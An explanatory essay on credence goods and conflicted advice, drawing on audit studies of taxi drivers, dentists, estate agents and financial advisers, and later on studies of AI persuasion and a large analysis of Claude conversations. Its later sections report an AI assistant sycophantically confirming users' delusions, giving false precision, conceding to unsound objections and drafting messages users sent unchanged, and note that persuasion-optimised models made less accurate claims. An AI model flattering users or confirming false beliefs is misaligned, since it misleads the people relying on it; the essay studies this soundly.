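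In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants enter a lottery for a real £97 prize and decide how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Some discussed the decision first with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The 572 people left after exclusions included the human advisers, so only about 420 made a decision.

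People rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy, more rational and more convincing than the human advisers, by almost one standard deviation on each. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI adviser, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without any advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The advice may still have had an effect. The difference between AI advice and no advice was £4.60, with a margin of error from about £10 less to £1 more, and £10 would be a third of the average donation. The study does show that people can rate two advisers very differently without acting very differently.

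The AI adviser also wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. The researchers told it to expect a question about the donation but gave it no outcome to aim for. When they asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it named a figure 64% of the time and recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It gave people little reason to change their plans, because it endorsed what they already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

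In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Having money at stake therefore doesn't protect people from an adviser who wants some of it. The students in the coin jar experiment also had real money at stake, and those who trusted a conflicted adviser ended up with less of it.

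The two donation results are compatible if an adviser's influence depends on whether the adviser is pursuing an outcome. Evidence that people ignore advisers with nothing to sell shouldn't reassure the homeowner, since his contractor is more like the canvasser.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the models' factual claims. Changes to a model's training or instructions that made it more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. The finding compares versions of AI systems, so it doesn't mean that the most convincing claim in a given conversation is the most likely to be false. But a receiver who learns that an adviser was optimised to persuade people should trust its factual claims less, however well it presents them.

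The homeowner should also be careful about what makes an adviser seem honest. In the study by Maier and colleagues, people rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it had agreed with them, equally so for human and AI advisers. A contractor who wants the homeowner to trust her on the foundations could start by agreeing with everything he says about the gutters.

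## Records of real advice: expert services and AI assistants

Researchers can judge advice in a laboratory experiment because they know the right answer, such as the number of coins in a jar. Outside the laboratory, often nobody knows whether advice was good, including the person who followed it. For example, if a homeowner pays for a repair to stabilize his walls and they don't move for ten years, he still won't know whether he needed it.

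Economists call such services *credence goods*, a term that Darby and Karni introduced in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with petrol, which you know before you buy it, clothes, which you can inspect in the shop, and wine, which you learn about by drinking it. With a credence good, you may never find out whether you bought the right thing. The seller can therefore sell you too much or too little, or charge you for work she didn't do. Customers' satisfaction is poor evidence that she did none of these, so researchers need another way to find out what the right advice would have been.

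### Passengers who seem not to know the way

Taxi rides are convenient to study because a satellite logger can record the route. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, had three men take 174 rides in Athens with hidden loggers. The men left the same taxi stand for the same destination a minute or two apart, each in a different role. One named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. Another, also speaking Greek, asked whether the driver knew the address and said he wasn't familiar with the city. The third said the same thing as the second, but in English.

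The average taxi ride was 12.9 kilometres, including one kilometre of unnecessary detours. Drivers took detours twice as long when passengers said they didn't know the city. They also overcharged 19% of English speakers and 7% of Greek speakers by applying the wrong tariff. Taxi tariffs are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor probably knows the tariff but not the route. Drivers seem to have cheated mainly in ways that each passenger was least likely to notice.

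(The 2011 version of the paper also reported that drivers cheated passengers in suits somewhat more. In the version published two years later, Balafoutas and colleagues found no effect of apparent income.)

Doctors may also prescribe differently when a patient seems informed. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) describes experiments in which Currie and colleagues sent students with identical flu-like complaints to doctors in Chinese hospitals. The doctors there earned kickbacks on medicines bought at the hospital pharmacy. They prescribed antibiotics to 64% of students in the ordinary case, but to only 39% of those who signalled that they knew about antibiotic misuse. In a related study by Lu, doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors would receive a kickback. This is unusually clear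 evidence of motive, because a doctor who simply believed in expensive medicines would have prescribed them with or without a kickback.

Apparent knowledge helped in both settings, and in Athens the passenger only had to keep quiet about his ignorance. The homeowner could try this too, but the contractor's questions about the cellar would probably reveal how little he knew. General knowledge is also less useful with a house. The students knew that antibiotics rarely help with flu, which is true of nearly every patient. If the homeowner says that most cracks are harmless, the contractor can agree and explain why this one isn't.

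### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk and colleagues studied advice that depends on the particular patient. They sent one man, with the same x-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth. According to the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who helped with the study, a dentist shouldn't fill it. He asked each dentist for an examination, a recommendation and a cost estimate.

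Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed one to six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

This gives one of the two numbers in the likelihood ratio from the first section. If dentists recommend fillings to 28% of people who don't need one, the ratio for such a recommendation can't be higher than 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, even if they never miss a tooth that does need one. A patient who starts with a one-in-five chance of needing a filling should then be at most 47% sure after hearing the recommendation. (The rate is for one man with one doubtful tooth, and would probably be lower for people with no decay at all.)

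In half of the experiment's conditions, the patient also told the dentist that he had uploaded his x-ray to an internet platform the day before, hadn't heard back yet, and was curious to see what both would recommend. Mentioning this second opinion made no significant difference. The study could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points, but the result isn't very surprising. A dentist who sincerely thinks a tooth needs filling has no reason to fear another opinion, and one who doesn't can say that the platform had only the x-ray to go on.

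A second opinion can reveal that advisers disagree. If the patient had picked two of these dentists at random, the chance that both would have recommended a filling was about 8%, and they might well have chosen different teeth. But the homeowner shouldn't expect the contractor to become more careful just because he says he will get a second opinion from a surveyor.

Two things a patient can see were better guides. For each extra day's wait for the next free appointment, the chance that a dentist recommended needless treatment was more than a percentage point lower. Dentists who displayed their prices also recommended significantly fewer needless fillings. The law requires them to display prices, but 60% of practices didn't. Gottschalk and colleagues think dentists with short waiting lists have more reason to find work, and those who follow one rule may also follow others. Neither explanation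 is certain, because the researchers didn't assign dentists their waiting lists. Patients may already avoid the worst dentists, which would shorten those dentists' waiting lists. Still, a contractor who is busy until spring has less to gain from a needless repair than one who can start tomorrow.

The study doesn't show how many of the fifty dentists were dishonest. In an undercover study of garages, Schneider found that mechanics often did too much or too little work, and that concern for their reputation made no difference, but likewise couldn't rule out incompetence. In India, Das and colleagues found unnecessary treatment at 70% of the medical providers their test patients visited. Levels were high in both public and private care, so patients might still get a lot of bad advice even if every financial motive were removed.

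### What advisers do for themselves

An adviser who believes her advice should follow it when her own money is at stake. Researchers can check whether estate agents do this, because agents sell their own houses as well as other people's.

An estate agent usually earns a percentage of the sale price, so she and her client both gain from a higher price, but she gains much less. Suppose she personally keeps 1.5%. If waiting a little longer would raise the price of a £300,000 house by 3.7%, she would earn about £170 extra for the additional viewings and phone calls, while her client would gain over £10,000. She therefore has a reason to tell him to accept an earlier, lower offer, and if he does, he will never learn what the next buyer would have paid.

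Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared sales of real estate agents' own houses with sales of their clients' houses. The agents' houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for other differences recorded in the data. This looks like what you would expect if agents wait for a better offer on their own houses but advise their clients not to.

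The comparison depends on the houses being otherwise alike, and later work casts doubt on that. In *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) also found that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta seemed to sell their own houses for 3% to 4% more than their clients' houses. But the difference faded once they included information from the text of the listings, which can mention features missing from the usual data, such as a new kitchen. They concluded that earlier studies had credited better advice for a premium that came from better houses. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), reports the same result.

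This is a strong objection to the 3.7% figure, but it may not be decisive. If agents write more careful listings for their own houses, controlling for the text would also hide some of the extra effort the comparison was meant to detect.

Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study by Domenighetti and colleagues, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If doctors and their families have exactly the operations they need, a quarter of everyone else's operations are unnecessary. But doctors and their families may be healthier, or may avoid some operations that would help them.

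The homeowner could check whether the contractor has strengthened the foundations of her own cracked house. Asking what she would do in his place would tell him much less, since she loses nothing by saying "I'd have it done tomorrow." Even her own repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because it takes only her time and the price of materials.

### Clients who arrive with a good plan

A receiver might also protect himself by making a sensible decision before he meets the adviser. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested something close to this by sending trained auditors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some auditors appeared to be chasing investments that had recently risen, a mistake that is profitable for advisers. Others held too much of their employer's stock, or already had a well-diversified portfolio of index funds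 with very low fees. Advisers had little to gain from leaving either portfolio alone.

The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who came with the low-fee portfolio. A good plan therefore didn't protect a client from advice to abandon it, but it could still help him if he wrote down his reasons for it beforehand and checked whether the adviser had given him any new ones.

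An investor with a bad plan might have left the meeting more pleased because the adviser agreed with him. Many people now take their questions to AI assistants, which earn no commission but may agree with them just as readily.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors work for Anthropic.) They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people with false beliefs, moral judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They call all three *disempowerment*.

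To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those that had almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to, because a transcript rarely includes what the person did next. When the risk was at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user having acted on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude wrote.

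| What might go wrong | Example of a severe case | Severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Borrowed moral judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

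A severe risk of false beliefs arose in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. For software development, which made up around 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. The overall average therefore understates the risk for people with questions about their relationships, such as whether to leave a spouse.

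These rates are approximate. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level, but the scale has only four levels, so this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The results cover only one company's assistant, whose users may differ from other people.

### Advice that people like

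Users often brought a belief to Claude, asked whether it was right, and built on it when Claude agreed. They rarely tested what Claude told them. Unlike the contractor in his sales pitch, Claude seldom invented a falsehood and talked someone into it. In one group of conversations, users took technical glitches and chance encounters as proof that people were spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The next most common fault was false precision, where Claude gave exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly.

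In other conversations, people asked Claude to decide things for them. Claude wrote messages to their partners and ex-partners, sometimes with instructions about when to send them, and many users sent the messages unchanged. Some users came back upset, typically saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition."

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which someone had apparently acted on a false belief also scored above average. Those in which someone had acted against their own values scored well below average, but the model used regret as one of the signs to identify them, so the low ratings partly reflect how these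 conversations were selected.

People who have adopted a false belief don't usually know that it is false, so they have no reason to mark the adviser down. This matters for the assistant's motive, or whatever in an AI system corresponds to one, because companies use people's preferences in training, often through a *preference model* that learns to score answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to draw this kind of bad advice from an assistant. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest didn't change the rate of bad advice much.

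Among the rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk rose during 2025, most sharply around June. New versions of Claude released shortly before then may have contributed, but the rise took months, and different people may have started using Claude or leaving ratings. The data aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

### When the adviser gives in

*Sycophancy* is researchers' term for an assistant's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. The homeowner can learn very little from winning an argument with an adviser that gives in to everybody, just as he learned nothing from losing one to the prepared contractor.

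Suppose an assistant concedes 95% of the time when the user's objection is sound and 80% of the time when it isn't. (These numbers are invented, since Sharma and colleagues didn't measure the rates.) The likelihood ratio of a concession is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A user who gave his objection an even chance of being sound should be only 54% sure of it after the assistant concedes. He learns much more if the assistant holds its ground. It does that for 5% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones, so his estimate should fall from 50% to 20%.

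One Claude user got round this problem while discussing surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. He thought the ratings measured happiness poorly. Claude defended them, he criticised the defence, and Claude told him he was right. But his criticism was fairly obvious, and he suspected that researchers in the field would have a reply, so he asked how a researcher who still defended the ratings would respond. The answer changed his mind on some points. He objected to the rest, and Claude again mostly agreed with him, so he asked it to answer its own message from the defender's side. The new arguments settled the remaining disagreement to his satisfaction.

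Claude evidently still had arguments against his criticism when it told him that he was right, and he would have missed them if he had stopped there. But he had no independent check on whether the new arguments were any good. The experiments with assigned answers showed that a model can defend a position on request whether or not the position is true. His final satisfaction isn't much evidence either, since the users whose delusions Claude confirmed were often satisfied too.

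His question is most useful for finding things to check. If the homeowner believes the crack in his house is harmless and an assistant agrees, he could ask the assistant what a surveyor who thought the house was sinking would say. If the assistant mentions doors that have begun to stick, he can try his doors.

He can also test for sycophancy directly. In one conversation he describes the crack and says he is sure the house is sinking. In a new one he gives the same description and says he is sure it isn't. If the assistant agrees with him both times, he can ignore its agreement. This would be harder with the contractor, who would remember him.

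### Bad advice that leaves no trace

The study didn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so it could detect a bad outcome only if the user mentioned it to Claude in the same conversation. Someone who sent a message that Claude had written, lost a friend over it and didn't mention it there isn't in the figures. If one in ten people who acted on a false belief gave some sign of it, the true rate would be about 0.5% instead of 0.048%. Nobody knows the actual fraction, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than 0.5%.

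It is equally hard to know what would have happened without the advice. A man who already believes that his neighbours are spying on him may go on believing it whatever Claude tells him. Without Claude, he might have asked a friend who talked him out of it, or visited a website full of people who agreed with him. The study also can't count the people Claude helped, because its lowest rating covers every harmless conversation. A conversation in which Claude talked somebody out of a delusion would get the same rating as one about a spreadsheet.

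Audits avoid part of this difficulty because the researchers know the right answer in advance. But Gottschalk and colleagues could send dentists only a patient who needed no filling, since leaving a real problem untreated during the study would have been unethical. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients need a filling and dentists find 18 of them, but also recommend needless fillings to 28% of the other 80, or about 22 people. Patients who heard only about the 22 might refuse every filling. They would avoid the needless ones but also miss the 18 that were needed, and an audit of healthy patients can't measure how much harm that would do.
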